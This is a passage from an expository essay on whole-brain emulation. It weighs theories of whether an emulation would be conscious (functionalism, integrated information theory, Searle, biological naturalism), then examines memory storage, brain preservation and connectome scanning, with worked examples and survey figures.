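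A scanned emulation would also run on ordinary processors that update many neurons in turn, rather than on one chip per neuron. Chalmers extends the series to this case by replacing the neurons with tiny people, who gradually take on more than one neuron's task and keep written records, until one person does all the work. He argues that if the causal organization survives among the marks on paper, the experience does too. Whether the experience would survive is contested. Shanahan notes in *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) that integrated information theory, for example, implies that consciousness fades as simulated neurons take over.

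A more practical worry is that the principle covers only exact isomorphs, while a real emulation would at best keep its errors below the brain's own noise. As Pelczar states it, mainstream functionalism also holds that systems with *similar* organizations have correspondingly similar minds. Without some such clause, the principle would never apply to a real emulation. Even with the clause, it doesn't specify which errors would matter. A model without serotonin might resemble the brain in most respects and still have very different experiences, or none.

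### The grain problem

A brain has functional organization at many levels, and the arguments don't settle which level experience depends on, which is called the *grain problem*. Chalmers notes that one could treat the two hemispheres as a system of two components. He requires a grain fine enough to determine behavior, but this allows strange systems because his definition of organization doesn't limit how many states a component can have. With enough states, one large component could determine all of a person's behavior.

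Pelczar uses this freedom to rerun the dancing argument with a spreadsheet. "Blocky" has a normal brain, except that his visual cortex is an automated Excel workbook. It looks up each pattern of incoming signals and sends out whatever a natural cortex would have sent. When a switch replaces the workbook with a natural cortex, the rest of his brain receives the same signals as before, so Blocky doesn't believe his experience has changed. If a sane, attentive person can't miss such a change, then his experience hasn't changed, and a spreadsheet can support vision as well as a cortex can.

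Pelczar accepts the result and defends input–output functionalism, even for a head containing nothing but spreadsheets. Mainstream functionalists could deny that Blocky's beliefs stay the same, since Pelczar relies on separate arguments that beliefs depend only on inputs and outputs. But it is hard to see where in Blocky's brain the new belief would form. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* instead requires that the relevant organization play a causal role in the system's own dynamics, which matching inputs and outputs can't guarantee. This is a sensible requirement for an emulation, which by definition has to reproduce internal causes, but it comes from a theory of what consciousness is, and the dancing argument doesn't support it. As evidence for mainstream functionalism, the argument proves too much, because it would also support the input–output functionalism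 that mainstream functionalists reject.

The earlier possibility that experience depends on *finer* detail than behavior does would matter more for emulation. Some chemical in the visual cortex might affect how vivid red looks without changing which neurons fire. Chalmers would answer that anyone who lost the chemical would have to notice the change, but this answer relies on the disputed premise about introspection.

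The philosophers William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale, as Cao (2022) explains in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, warn against using different levels of detail for minds and brains when comparing species. If we describe human and octopus brains as loosely as we use the word "pain" in everyday life, the brains look alike too. If we describe the brains in detail, they differ, but so do the roles of the two pains when described in the same detail. They argue that much of the apparent evidence for multiple realizability comes from describing the mind loosely and the brain in detail.

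### Whether anything else can do a neuron's job

The replacement arguments begin with a chip that does everything a neuron does. Cao doubts that such a chip could exist, because neurons do far more than send spikes, and what a part has to do limits what it can be made of. In her example, a green duplicate of a brain is probably impossible, even though color isn't part of the brain's function, because no set of green materials could do everything a brain does.

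Cao's examples come from neuroscience. Neurons respond to nitric oxide, a gas that spreads to cells that share no synapse with its source. Astrocytes, a type of glia, regulate synapses and directly control startle responses in fruit flies. A neuron's inputs also change the neuron itself, which affects how it responds later, and Cao counts these changes among its outputs. The timing has to be right too, because many mental processes depend on fast reactions. Simulating a single interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond takes an enormous amount of computing.

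Pelczar distinguishes Cao's view from Block's, since the two are easy to confuse. Block thinks biology contributes something to consciousness beyond its function, whereas Cao's objection is functionalist and holds that biology matters because nothing else can perform the function. Cao says her argument is therefore compatible with organizational invariance. The principle could be true and still be useless to emulators, if the only isomorphs of brains are other brains. In a 2024 passage quoted in *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain*, the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta similarly wrote that a perfect input–output equivalent of a neuron would have to be "something more like a duplicate".

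Functionalists can answer that this makes emulation harder but not impossible. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) points out that one can read the evidence about neural complexity as a constraint on which algorithms would be conscious. If nitric oxide matters, the algorithm needs a variable for it, as it would for serotonin. Some of the detail may not matter. A forum reply titled *No software/hardware separation in the brain* suggests that leaving out ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy, might merely remove a source of error.

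The answer relies on scale separation somewhere above single molecules. Cao is agnostic or even optimistic about reproducing very specific abilities under restricted conditions, where fewer functions matter. She is doubtful about reproducing the whole brain in ordinary life, which a mind emulation has to do.

### One neuron and three replacements

The choice of grain affects the verdict, as a small example with invented numbers shows. Neuron N receives spikes from neurons A and B, which each fire ten times a second. Every incoming spike raises N's voltage by 5 mV, and the rise decays with a time constant of 20 ms. If the total rise reaches 7 mV, N fires and resets.

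When A and B fire together, the voltage reaches 10 mV, so N fires ten times a second. When they alternate, 50 milliseconds apart, the rise from one spike shrinks to 0.4 mV before the next arrives, so the voltage peaks at about 5.4 mV and N does not fire. A neuromodulator can lower N's threshold to 4 mV, so that every incoming spike makes it fire.

We can replace N with each of three models in turn. The rate model (level 3 in the roadmap) receives only the average firing rates of A and B. The spiking model (level 4) receives each spike but has a fixed threshold. The biochemical model (level 6) also tracks the neuromodulator's concentration and its effect on the threshold.

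| Spikes per second | Real neuron | Rate model | Spiking model | Biochemical model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B together | 10 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| A and B alternating | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Alternating, neuromodulator present | 20 | 5 | 0 | 20 |

A and B have the same average rates in every row, so the rate model must produce the same output for every row. Here its maker has tuned it to the average of the first two rows.

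Behavior might still be unchanged. Suppose a muscle responds to the total from 100 such neurons, half with inputs that arrive together and half with inputs that alternate. The real neurons send 50 × 10 = 500 spikes a second, and the rate models send 100 × 5 = 500. If every error in the brain canceled out like this, the result would count as a mind under input–output functionalism but not under mainstream functionalism, because no model in the group behaves like the neuron it replaces.

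The spiking model satisfies mainstream functionalism as long as the brain's chemistry stays constant. Once the neuromodulator arrives, the model gets even N's spikes wrong. The biochemical model gets all three rows right and would satisfy a functionalism that includes chemical concentrations in the causal role. It leaves out individual molecules, but that would matter only if experience depended on them.

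Suppose N also releases nitric oxide. In a partly replaced brain, N's replacement would have to release real gas, because the living cells around it would not respond to a simulated one. In a complete emulation, the surrounding cells are simulated too, so a number representing the gas's concentration can change how they respond. Cao's objection is therefore most damaging to the middle cases in Chalmers's series, where chips and living cells have to work together. A scanned emulation never passes through that stage, but the argument that it is conscious depends on those cases.

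## Theories on which the machine or the living body matters

Functionalists disagree about how finely an emulation has to copy the brain's organization, but several other theories hold that copying the organization is not enough at any level of detail. On these theories, an emulation could match the brain neuron for neuron and still feel nothing, because it runs on the wrong kind of machine or because it isn't alive. Experts take these views seriously. *AI and Consciousness* (Schwitzgebel, 2026) lists Anil Seth, Peter Godfrey-Smith, Ned Block and John Searle among the prominent theorists who think conscious AI is a distant prospect, if it is possible at all. It also describes a substantial chance of conscious AI in the near term as a mainstream expert view.

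### Integrated information theory

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's *integrated information theory* (IIT) starts from the properties of experience and uses them to set requirements for the physical system that has it. In *Integrated Information Theory*, Tononi and Boly (2025) list five properties that they think every conceivable experience has: it exists for the one who has it, and it is specific, unified, definite in its borders, and structured. They require the physical system to have matching properties, so its parts must affect one another in a specific way, as a single whole with definite borders and an internal structure. These requirements concern *cause–effect power*, meaning what would happen to some parts if an experimenter set other parts to chosen states.

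IIT measures unity by *integrated information*, written φ (phi). To find it, one cuts the system at its weakest point and measures how much less the separated parts determine about the system's previous and next states. If some cut makes no difference, φ is zero and the system is several systems side by side. Where candidate systems overlap, only the one with the highest φ counts, and Tononi and his colleagues call it a *complex*. The theory holds that a complex's full pattern of causes and effects, its *cause–effect structure*, fully accounts for what its experience is like.

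Two invented devices, a loop and a counter, show how this differs from counting states and outputs. Each has two switches, A and B, and lights a lamp only when both are at 0. At each step of the loop, A takes B's previous value, and B takes the opposite of A's previous value. At each step of the counter, A flips, and B becomes 1 if A and B had different values and 0 otherwise.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
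|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop (A, B) | 00 | 01 | 11 | 10 | 00 |
| Counter (A, B) | 00 | 10 | 01 | 11 | 00 |
| Lamp (both) | on | off | off | off | on |

If we rename the counter's states, its update rule is the same as the loop's, so the counter emulates the loop under the roadmap's strict definition. But the switches influence each other differently. Suppose we cut the loop's wire from A to B and feed B random values instead. The chance that the device moves to its correct next state falls from 1 to 1/2, a loss of log₂(1 ÷ ½) = 1 bit. Cutting the wire from B to A also loses 1 bit. In the counter, A never depends on B, so blocking B's influence on A causes no loss, and φ is zero. (The full calculation also covers previous states, but the result is the same.) Under integrated information theory, the loop is therefore one thing, with a minimal degree of consciousness, while the counter is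 not. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) cites several published examples of systems that go through the same states but differ in integrated information.

### A computer that simulates four logic gates

A modeler might respond by copying the brain neuron by neuron, so that each copied neuron depends on the copies of its neighbors. *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) argues that this doesn't help if the copies exist only in software.

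*Only what exists can cause* (Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues, 2022) summarizes a comparison between a simple system and a basic stored-program computer that simulates it. The simple system, PQRS, consists of four logic gates. It forms a single complex, with integrated information (φ) above zero and many causes and effects among its parts. The computer has 117 gates and, once programmed, does everything PQRS does, but as a whole it has a φ of zero. Some of its parts, such as the memory registers and the clock, have a little integrated information, but their cause–effect structures are trivial. Those structures are unrelated to PQRS and would be the same if the computer were simulating another system.

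The four values in the computer's memory do depend on one another in the right way, once per cycle of the program, so a functionalist can object that the analysis should treat each value, together with the circuits that update it, as one large unit. IIT does allow large units, and Tononi and Boly think the units that matter in the brain may be groups of neurons. But they require each unit to be integrated internally, so that nobody can build a unified system out of parts that are not themselves unified. Grouping a computer's gates by what the program uses them for doesn't meet this requirement.

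Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, suspected that a computer running a detailed simulation of a brain would divide into many tiny complexes, because each element in a digital circuit has few inputs and outputs. Tononi and Boly now say that the result holds for computers of any size, and that putting the computer in a robot makes no difference.

If IIT is right, a brain emulation on a conventional computer could pass every test of activity and behavior without being a mind emulation. More biological detail wouldn't help, because even a model that tracked every molecule would still be a program, and IIT applies to the circuits that run it.

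### Why neuromorphic hardware might be different

IIT doesn't require living tissue. According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), a silicon brain with a causal structure very similar to a natural brain's would be conscious in the same sense that we are. The most likely way to build one is with *neuromorphic* hardware, in which physical circuits act as neurons and connect as neurons do. In the talk *Is a Turing test for intelligence equivalent to a Turing test for consciousness?*, the neuroscientist Christof Koch said that human-level consciousness requires such hardware.

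Calling a chip neuromorphic does not show that its simulated neurons are separate physical parts. If one circuit updated a thousand of them in turn, they would not be a thousand physical parts acting on one another, and the argument about the 117-gate computer might apply again. Tononi and colleagues explicitly exclude fully neuromorphic computers from their conclusion, so their work gives a reason for hope but no positive result. A company that claimed on these grounds to have emulated a mind would have to publish the chip's wiring as well as its software.

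### Objections to integrated information theory

Signals travel in loops in a *recurrent* network but only move forward in a *feed-forward* one. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2023) states that a feed-forward network always has a φ of zero, but that one can be built to match the inputs and outputs of any recurrent system with discrete states. *The unfolding argument* (Doerig, Schurger and colleagues, 2019) uses this equivalence to argue against IIT. Suppose we replace a conscious person's recurrent brain with a feed-forward equivalent. The replacement gives the same answers in every experiment, so no experiment could support the claim that only the original was conscious. Doerig and colleagues conclude that IIT, and any other theory that identifies consciousness with causal structure, is either false or untestable.

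Tononi and Boly reply that this treats consciousness as something a system does, which is the point in dispute. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* adds that we trust reports from healthy adults because we know from our own case that such reports go with experience, but we don't know this about the replacement. This is a fair defense of testing the theory on humans, but there is still no direct test of the theory's conclusion about an emulation, or of the functionalist's opposite conclusion.

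The computer scientist Scott Aaronson showed that IIT implies a large grid of simple elements could be highly conscious, and he rejected the theory for that reason. Tononi and Boly accept the implication. They answer that intuition is a poor guide, and that much of the cortex at the back of the brain, which they think supports our experience of space, is arranged like a grid. But those grids are part of a living brain that does much else, so their role in our experience is weak evidence that a grid would feel anything by itself.

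The theory's mathematics also doesn't strictly follow from its starting points. Tononi and Boly consider it inconceivable that an experience could lack unity, but they concede in a note that one can deny the corresponding physical requirement without absurdity. Someone could agree that all experience is unified but explain the unity differently, perhaps by saying that speech, memory and planning can all draw on the same information. The conclusion about computers depends on the physical requirement, so it is much less certain than the introspection the theory starts from.

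Even someone who accepts the theory could not calculate the answer for a brain. A complex of n two-state units can have up to 2ⁿ − 1 irreducible cause–effect links, which Tononi and Boly call *distinctions*. The maximum is 15 for four gates but about 10^91 for 302 units, the number of neurons in a roundworm. Any judgment about a real emulation will therefore have to rest on general features of the hardware.

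### Searle's storm

Searle (1980) reached a similar conclusion decades earlier without using a measure of consciousness. In *Minds, brains, and programs*, he imagines a man who knows no Chinese but follows English instructions for matching Chinese symbols to one another. The man's written answers are as good as a native speaker's, yet he understands none of them. Searle concludes that running a program can't be enough for understanding, whatever the program is.

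One reply Searle considers is essentially brain emulation, in which the program reproduces the firing at every synapse of a Chinese speaker's brain. In response, he imagines the man operating a huge set of water pipes, with each connection standing for a synapse. The man looks up which valves to turn, and the right answers come out at the end. Searle thinks it is absurd to say that the man, the pipes or the two together understand Chinese. In his view, the pipes copy the formal pattern of the firing but not the brain's causal power to produce mental states. Nobody expects a simulated fire to burn down the neighborhood or a simulated rainstorm to leave anyone wet, and he sees no reason to expect more from a simulated mind. Tononi and Koch make the same point with a simulated star, which doesn't bend space around the computer.

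Searle's "simulation" includes what the roadmap calls emulation. However faithful the model is, the physical events in the machine are still changes of voltage in transistors, so calling the project emulation doesn't answer his objection. But he doesn't claim that only neurons can produce a mind. Whether some other chemistry could do so is, for him, an empirical question, like whether photosynthesis could work without chlorophyll.

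### Things that survive simulation

Chalmers replied to the storm example that a simulated computer really is a computer. A commenter on the forum post *Contra Anil Seth on AI consciousness* gives more everyday examples: a simulated calculator really adds, and an emulated Atari really lets you play the game.

Searle thinks a computer that prints "4" does not understand what 4 means. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* describes a view on which even a computer's calculation is only "as-if" calculation. Even so, an accountant can rely on the total whether or not the machine understands it, so at least one activity remains useful when simulated without understanding.

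The storm and calculator examples thus cancel out, so Searle has to rely on the example of the pipes. Many people find it absurd that pipes could understand anything, but few can clearly imagine a plumbing system with 10^15 connections, and someone who saw only the brain's cells would also think it unlikely to understand anything. A more serious weakness is that Searle doesn't explain how to find out which materials have the right causal powers. He calls the question empirical, yet he also holds that a system could behave perfectly without those powers. IIT at least specifies which causal powers matter and how to look for them in a circuit.

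### Views that tie experience to life

Searle thought the mind probably depends on its biochemistry as much as milk production does. Godfrey-Smith and Seth have tried to identify what the mind depends on.

A living cell must keep taking in energy and materials or it falls apart. In *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism*, Godfrey-Smith traces a path from this activity to simple forms of cognition, and from there to experience. In his account, experience belongs to cognitive processes that are part of a metabolism. He also emphasizes the physical character of nervous systems. IAI's *Studies on animal minds suggest consciousness is not computation* presents his argument that consciousness arises from rhythmic electrical oscillations across the membranes of brain cells, and that artificial hardware is unlikely to reproduce them. A program at level 5 of the roadmap can calculate these oscillations, but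 the calculation does not produce them in the chips.

*Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (Seth, 2025) gives the most developed recent version of *biological naturalism*, the view that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. Seth connects this view to *predictive processing*, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its incoming signals and corrects its errors. Some of those signals, such as the heartbeat, come from inside the body, and predicting them well helps keep the body within the limits it needs to survive. Seth thinks artificial consciousness becomes more plausible as machines become more like brains or living things, so we can't judge its plausibility by intelligence alone.

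*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* invited commentaries on the article, and even the friendly ones dispute its reasons. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, welcomes the biological approach but thinks Seth's ambitious use of predictive processing is probably a mistake. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, objects that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to living systems. If so, an engineer might be able to build them into a machine, and "biological" would be a misleading name for what consciousness needs. *Diverse Intelligence*, a reply that draws on research into hybrids of evolved and engineered materials, calls it very unlikely that anyone can set convincing limits on what consciousness can be made of.

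It is often unclear what these views rule out, so Schwitzgebel, in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, separates two versions and finds neither entirely compelling. On the first, which resembles Cao's view, computers can't perform the functions consciousness requires. An emulation that did everything a brain does would refute this version. On the second, which resembles Block's view, computers are simply made of the wrong material. Even a perfect emulation couldn't refute that, and defenders of this version need to explain why the material matters.

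### Whether emulating the body would help

An obvious response is to emulate the body too. According to *Why AI Will Never Be Conscious*, the page for Alex O'Connor's interview with Seth, some neurons interact directly with metabolism, so a complete brain simulation would have to include metabolism.

An emulation of Ana could include a simulated stomach, liver and bloodstream. When her simulated blood sugar fell, her simulated neurons would respond, and she would say she was hungry. If metabolism matters because of how it affects the brain, these additions would supply what the emulation was missing. They would take a lot of computation, since they would probably require simulating chemical concentrations in the brain (level 6) and at least a coarse model of several organs, but this is the same kind of work as adding serotonin.

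Metabolism might instead matter because a living thing is at risk of dying. If Ana's simulated liver fails, the computer is unharmed and its operator can restart her from yesterday's file. To meet this requirement, the machine itself would have to work to stay in existence, perhaps by finding its own energy and repairing its own parts. A simulated body doesn't do that, but a robot might, even without living cells. The critical essay *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"* notes that Seth is open to consciousness in artificial systems that are "in some relevant sense alive".

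If experience needs living cells themselves, emulating the body would not produce experience, because a simulated metabolism does not keep any cells alive. *Can artificial systems become conscious?* grants that simulated regulation differs physically from real regulation, but points out that this difference alone doesn't show that biology is necessary.

Dreams count against the idea that experience requires acting in the world, since people have vivid experiences while they are largely cut off from it. Tononi and Boly go further and suggest that a lump of lab-grown tissue organized like the back of the cortex might be highly conscious with no senses or limbs. Neither case counts against the metabolic views, because a dreamer still has a heartbeat and a metabolism, and the tissue's cells have a metabolism too.

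### What would tell the theories apart

Two of the best-known theories of consciousness require much less. According to *global workspace theory*, information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many of its systems at once, such as those for memory, speech and planning. According to *higher-order theories*, a mental state is conscious when the system represents itself as being in that state. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Consciousness and AI* notes that conventional computers appear able to have such features. An accurate brain emulation would have them because it would copy the brain's workspace and its representations of its own states.

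*Recurrent processing theory* is harder to classify. *Consciousness in the Brain* describes it as the view that feedback within the brain's sensory areas may be enough for experience, even if the person can't report it. An emulation would reproduce this feedback in software. Whether that is enough for experience depends on whether the theory is about the flow of information or, as Doerig and colleagues read it, about physical causal structure.

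In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium published an experiment on people in *Nature* that tested global workspace theory against IIT, and the results challenged important predictions of both. Such experiments are less help with emulation, because the brain's organization, physical causal structure and living cells are all present in every human subject. An emulation would separate them, but it would make the same reports whichever theory was true.

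One difference between the theories is hard to test. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* points out that inactive elements count in IIT, because a silent neuron that could have fired is part of the causal structure. IIT therefore predicts that disabling neurons that were about to stay silent would change a person's experience, while a theory based only on activity predicts no change. But disabling those neurons would alter nothing else in the brain, and so would not affect what the person says about the experience.

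Brain measurements have a similar limit. Doctors can stimulate an unresponsive patient's brain with a magnetic pulse and measure how complex the electrical response is. Tononi's group based this method on IIT, and it works well in people whose state of consciousness is known. A good emulation would produce an equally complex simulated response, but under IIT this would not be evidence of consciousness, because the response that matters is the hardware's.

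Few theorists state their requirements in terms of the roadmap's levels, so the levels in this table are estimates based on what each theory treats as relevant.

| Theory | Level of detail | Hardware | Body | Possible test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global workspace | Enough to reproduce what the brain broadcasts, probably level 4 | Any computer that can run the model | None, apart from normal inputs | In humans, whether broadcasting occurs when and only when people are conscious of something |
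| Higher-order | Enough to reproduce the brain's representations of its own states, probably level 4 | Any computer that can run the model | None, apart from normal inputs | In humans, whether losing these representations removes experience or only reports of it |
| Recurrent processing | Enough to reproduce feedback in sensory areas, probably level 4 | Any computer, or physical feedback loops if causal structure matters | None, apart from normal inputs | In humans, signs of experience when there is sensory feedback but no report |
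| Integrated information | Whichever scale gives the highest φ, in the hardware and not only the software | Circuits with a brain-like causal structure, possibly neuromorphic | None | In humans, predictions about which brain areas support experience; none on the emulation itself |
| Searle's causal powers | No level of software is enough | Any material with the brain's relevant powers | A robot body adds nothing | None that he specifies |
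| Membrane oscillations | At least level 5, but software alone is not enough | Something that physically oscillates as brain tissue does | Unclear | In animals or humans, whether disrupting the oscillations but not the spikes changes experience |
| Bodily regulation as a function | Probably level 6 | Any computer that can run the model | A simulated body with a metabolism | Whether brain models without a metabolism fail to match real brains |
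| Self-maintenance | Unclear | A machine that has to keep itself going | A real one, though not necessarily of living cells | None that reports or behavior could settle |
| Living cells | No level of software is enough | Living tissue | A real metabolism | None that reports or behavior could settle |

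## What it takes to capture one particular brain

Even if one of the more permissive theories is right, and any accurate brain emulation has experiences whatever machine runs it, those experiences might not belong to any particular person. A model built from parameter values typical of human brains could think, feel and learn as people do without having any particular person's memories, which would make it a mind emulation but not a person emulation.

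A species-generic emulation (the roadmap's criterion 4) needs the full capacity to learn that is typical of its species, and an individual emulation (criterion 5) also needs most of what one brain has already learned. If a rat learned its way through a maze last week, an emulation of that rat would head for the food on its first run, while a generic rat emulation would have to explore the maze. Sandberg and Bostrom add that people who know an animal should be able to recognize it in its emulation.

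To judge whether a team has got from 4 to 5, we need to check what information it captured from the brain before we ask whether the emulation is the same person. Suppose Ana has memorized a password and never written it down. People who disagree about whether an emulation would be Ana can still agree on how to check whether it has her password. If the data from her brain don't contain the password, the emulation can't get it from them, whichever theory of personal identity is correct.

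Some of the information in the emulation can come from brains other than Ana's, though. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* describes what a genuine upload of one fly could look like, with images of its brain supplying the wiring and experiments on thousands of other flies filling in what the images can't show. Data from other animals can safely be used only for properties that hardly vary between individuals, so a modeler needs to know where the differences between brains lie.

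### Where a brain might store what it has learned

Learning could leave its mark in at least four places, and some are much easier to see than others.

| Possible store | What learning would change | Whether electron microscopy shows it |
|---|---|---|
| Connection pattern | Which neurons share a synapse | Yes, if the tissue is in good condition |
| Synaptic strength | The number and type of receptors at a synapse | Indirectly, for example through the synapse's size |
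| Excitability | Ion channels that make a neuron fire more or less readily | Hardly |
| Molecular state | Chemical changes to proteins, or to the packaging of DNA | Hardly |

These stores can overlap, as when a molecular state maintains the strength of a synapse. *Scientists discover “glue” that holds memory together in fascinating neuroscience breakthrough* (Dolan, 2024) reports that a molecule called KIBRA anchors an enzyme that keeps synapses strong, so a memory can outlast the proteins that first held it.

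There is good evidence that long-term memory depends on stable structure rather than continuous activity. In *What are memories made of?*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) point out that long-term memories survive surgery in which doctors cool a patient until the brain's electrical activity stops. Drugs that block protein production disrupted a memory if an animal received them around the time of training, but had no effect on recall when given six or more days later. Since 2012, experimenters have also made animals recall a particular memory by using light to reactivate neurons that took part in learning.

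In *Functional recovery of the adult murine hippocampus after cryopreservation by vitrification*, German, Akdaş and colleagues (2026) cooled slices of mouse hippocampus, a region important for memory, until the tissue became a glass. This stopped the movement of molecules as well as electrical activity. After rewarming, the neurons fired and exchanged signals again, and their synapses could still grow stronger with use. When the team tried this with whole brains, one attempt in three produced usable tissue. The experiment shows that a brain circuit can restart from its structure alone. It doesn't show that any memory survived, because synapses could lose their earlier changes and still be able to strengthen, and the slices last only 10 to 15 hours.

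It is harder to say which structures hold the memories. Most studies support synapses, but Abraham, Jones and Glanzman (2019), in *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?*, found that conclusive evidence was still missing. One difficulty is that the small spines on which many synapses sit can disappear from hippocampal neurons in the cold and return in the same places on rewarming. If memories survive this, something besides the spines must store the spines' locations.

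### What neuroscientists think

In *What is memory?* (2016), Poo and colleagues wrote of "a clear consensus" that memories reside in specific assemblies of synapses. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues tested that claim between August and October 2024 by surveying specialists in the physical basis of memory and people who had presented work at a computational neuroscience conference. Of the specialists they could reach, 33 responded (12.1%), as did 279 of the conference group (7.3%). Of these 312 people, 230 finished the survey.

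| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Do long-term memories consist mainly of changes in connections and their strengths, rather than molecular or subcellular details? | 70.5% agreed |
| Could someone in principle read at least one non-trivial memory from a static snapshot of a brain, including its molecules? | 45.6% agreed, 32.1% disagreed |
| How likely is it that a well-preserved brain retains enough information to decode some long-term memories? | Median 41% |
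| How likely is it that an emulation with the animal's memories could be built from its brain structure, plus recordings from other members of its species? | Median 40% |
| The same, but with recordings from that animal's own cells? | Median 62% |

The 70.5% is a majority but not a consensus. The answers behind the 41% median were also split, clustering around 10% and 75%. The specialists were less optimistic on this question than the conference group (medians of 30% and 50%), but the difference was not statistically significant.

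Most respondents thought that memories are stored in connections between neurons rather than in molecules, and a majority also thought that reading a memory would require measuring at least some individual biomolecules. These views are compatible because the receptors at a synapse help determine its strength. Someone can also believe that memories are stored in the connections but doubt that anyone could read them there. When asked what else would be needed to read a memory, 46.5% chose recordings of changing activity and 43.0% chose information about the animal's experiences and mental states.

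An emulator can run the model in the maze and watch where it goes, so she doesn't need to interpret the wiring. But she does need to know how the cells behave, and the rise from 40% to 62% suggests respondents thought recordings from other animals were a poor substitute for the animal's own.

These are opinions about experiments nobody has done, and they may not represent the field because response rates were so low. The survey also didn't distinguish memories of events from skills, which the brain may store differently. Support is higher among people who work on preserving humans for future revival. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 22 of them on the statement about connections, and 81% of those who chose a standard answer agreed. But they had already committed themselves to a field that depends on something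 like that statement being true.

### What survives preservation

Mapping every synapse destroys the brain, so someone has to preserve it first. The survey asked about *aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation*, in which chemicals called aldehydes lock the tissue's proteins in place and antifreeze compounds then allow cold storage without ice. This method preserves the wiring and should keep most of the proteins and other large molecules where they were. But all activity stops, and the differences in charge and concentration across cell membranes disappear. Ana would lose whatever she was thinking at the time, but she could keep her childhood memories if long-term memory is structural.

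The method works well in the laboratory. *Independent verification by the Brain Preservation Foundation*, written by the founder of the preservation company Nectome, describes how the neuroscientists Ken Hayworth and Sebastian Seung examined a rabbit brain and a pig brain. They followed neurons through 3D images of randomly chosen samples and judged the tissue *traceable*, meaning that one can follow each synapse back to the cells it connects. The procedure on those brains began before death, which the law doesn't allow for humans. Nectome has since preserved a pig's brain after death, and the images again appear traceable.

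Preservation must begin very soon after blood flow stops. Nectome's founder puts the limit at 12 minutes, while Future Timeline (2026) gives about 14 minutes in its account of the same research. The founder's best-preserved human brain came from a man whose preservation began about 90 minutes after death, and Hayworth didn't think it was traceable. Because the company sells preservation, its admission of failure is more persuasive than its claims of success, although outsiders checked some of those claims.

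Other human results are no better. *Organ donation and brain preservation after assisted dying* reports on a brain that pathologists removed about 20 hours after death. Synapses were still visible, but the tissue was full of small holes. *Honey, I shrunk the brain* discusses samples from a man's brain that was frozen without aldehydes. Synapses were identifiable, but the tissue had shrunk severely. An emulation requires knowing which neurons each synapse connects, so being able to see the synapses is not enough.

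A healthy appearance at low magnification doesn't prove that a brain's wiring has been preserved. Slaughter, Garrood and colleagues (2026), in *Perfusion quality does not necessarily predict ultrastructural preservation after hyperosmotic brain perfusion*, treated three human brains and a dog's with a preservative. It seemed to have spread well, but electron microscopy revealed shrunken cell branches and distorted membranes. In Garrood, Keberle and colleagues (2026), *Cryopreservation of aldehyde-fixed whole brains*, antifreeze took about nine months to soak through whole human brains, but the electron microscope images that showed good structure came from small samples of dog brain. Anyone who claims to have preserved a person's wiring should be able to produce electron microscope images showing good structure in that person's brain.

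### What a scan records

The largest detailed scans of mammalian brains cover only small pieces. Superinteressante's *Cientistas revelam o mapa mais detalhado do cérebro de um mamífero* describes a map of one cubic millimeter of mouse brain, with 523 million synapses and more than 200,000 neurons, about 0.3% of a mouse's total. The researchers had recorded neural activity in the same tissue while the mouse watched videos, so they could compare it with the connections between cells. *The Extremely Brilliant Brain* provides images of an entire human brain, but at a resolution too coarse to show synapses.

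Cost is one obstacle. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that reconstructing a neuron cost $16,500 for the original roundworm connectome and about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 per neuron, reconstructing a mouse's 70 million neurons would cost $7 billion, though mammalian neurons are larger and harder to check.

A complete scan would still leave out much of what distinguishes Ana's brain. Electron microscopy reveals little about transmitters, receptors and ion channels, which together determine how strong a synapse is and how readily a neuron fires. A promising alternative is *expansion microscopy*, in which researchers label chosen molecules and swell the tissue until an ordinary light microscope can resolve its synapses. But inferring function directly from structure is an unsolved problem, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, partly because very few datasets contain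 both structure and activity from the same animal.

Errors in synaptic strength might not matter much for a neuron's ordinary work. McKenzie and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers cut whole branches off neurons in the visual cortex, destroying thousands of synapses, and the cells still responded most strongly to lines at much the same angles. Memories may be more fragile, as an example with invented numbers illustrates.

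Suppose odor A activates 100 of a neuron's synapses and odor B activates another 100, all with a strength of 1. Training strengthens the A synapses by 5%, so A now delivers 105 and B still delivers 100. This difference of 5 is the memory. Suppose a scan then measures each synapse's strength with a random error of 30%. Over 100 synapses most of the error cancels out, so each total is off by about 0.3 × √100 = 3. A model neuron built from the scan would respond almost normally to either odor. But the error in the difference between the totals is about √(3² + 3²) = 4.2, nearly as large as the memory, so the model would respond more strongly to the wrong odor about one time in eight.

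If the modeler set every synapse to the species' average strength, the neuron would respond normally but the memory would be lost. The model would be good enough for a generic emulation, but not for emulating a particular individual. Spreading the memory over 100 such neurons would make random errors nearly harmless, but it wouldn't help if the scan couldn't detect that synapses had been strengthened.

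### Differences between individuals

Flies are well suited to measuring how much wiring varies, since researchers can now compare whole connectomes. According to The New Indian Express' *Scientists map 300 million connections in fruit fly brain*, a comparison of a male with a female found 289 neurons unique to males, 71 unique to females, and 138 that both have but in different forms. These are probably counts of neuron types, not single cells. Comparing one male with one female can't show how much two males differ, and the researchers say they need many more connectomes to learn how much individuals vary. Errors in the maps, such as those in the fly's compass circuit, also make variation harder to measure.

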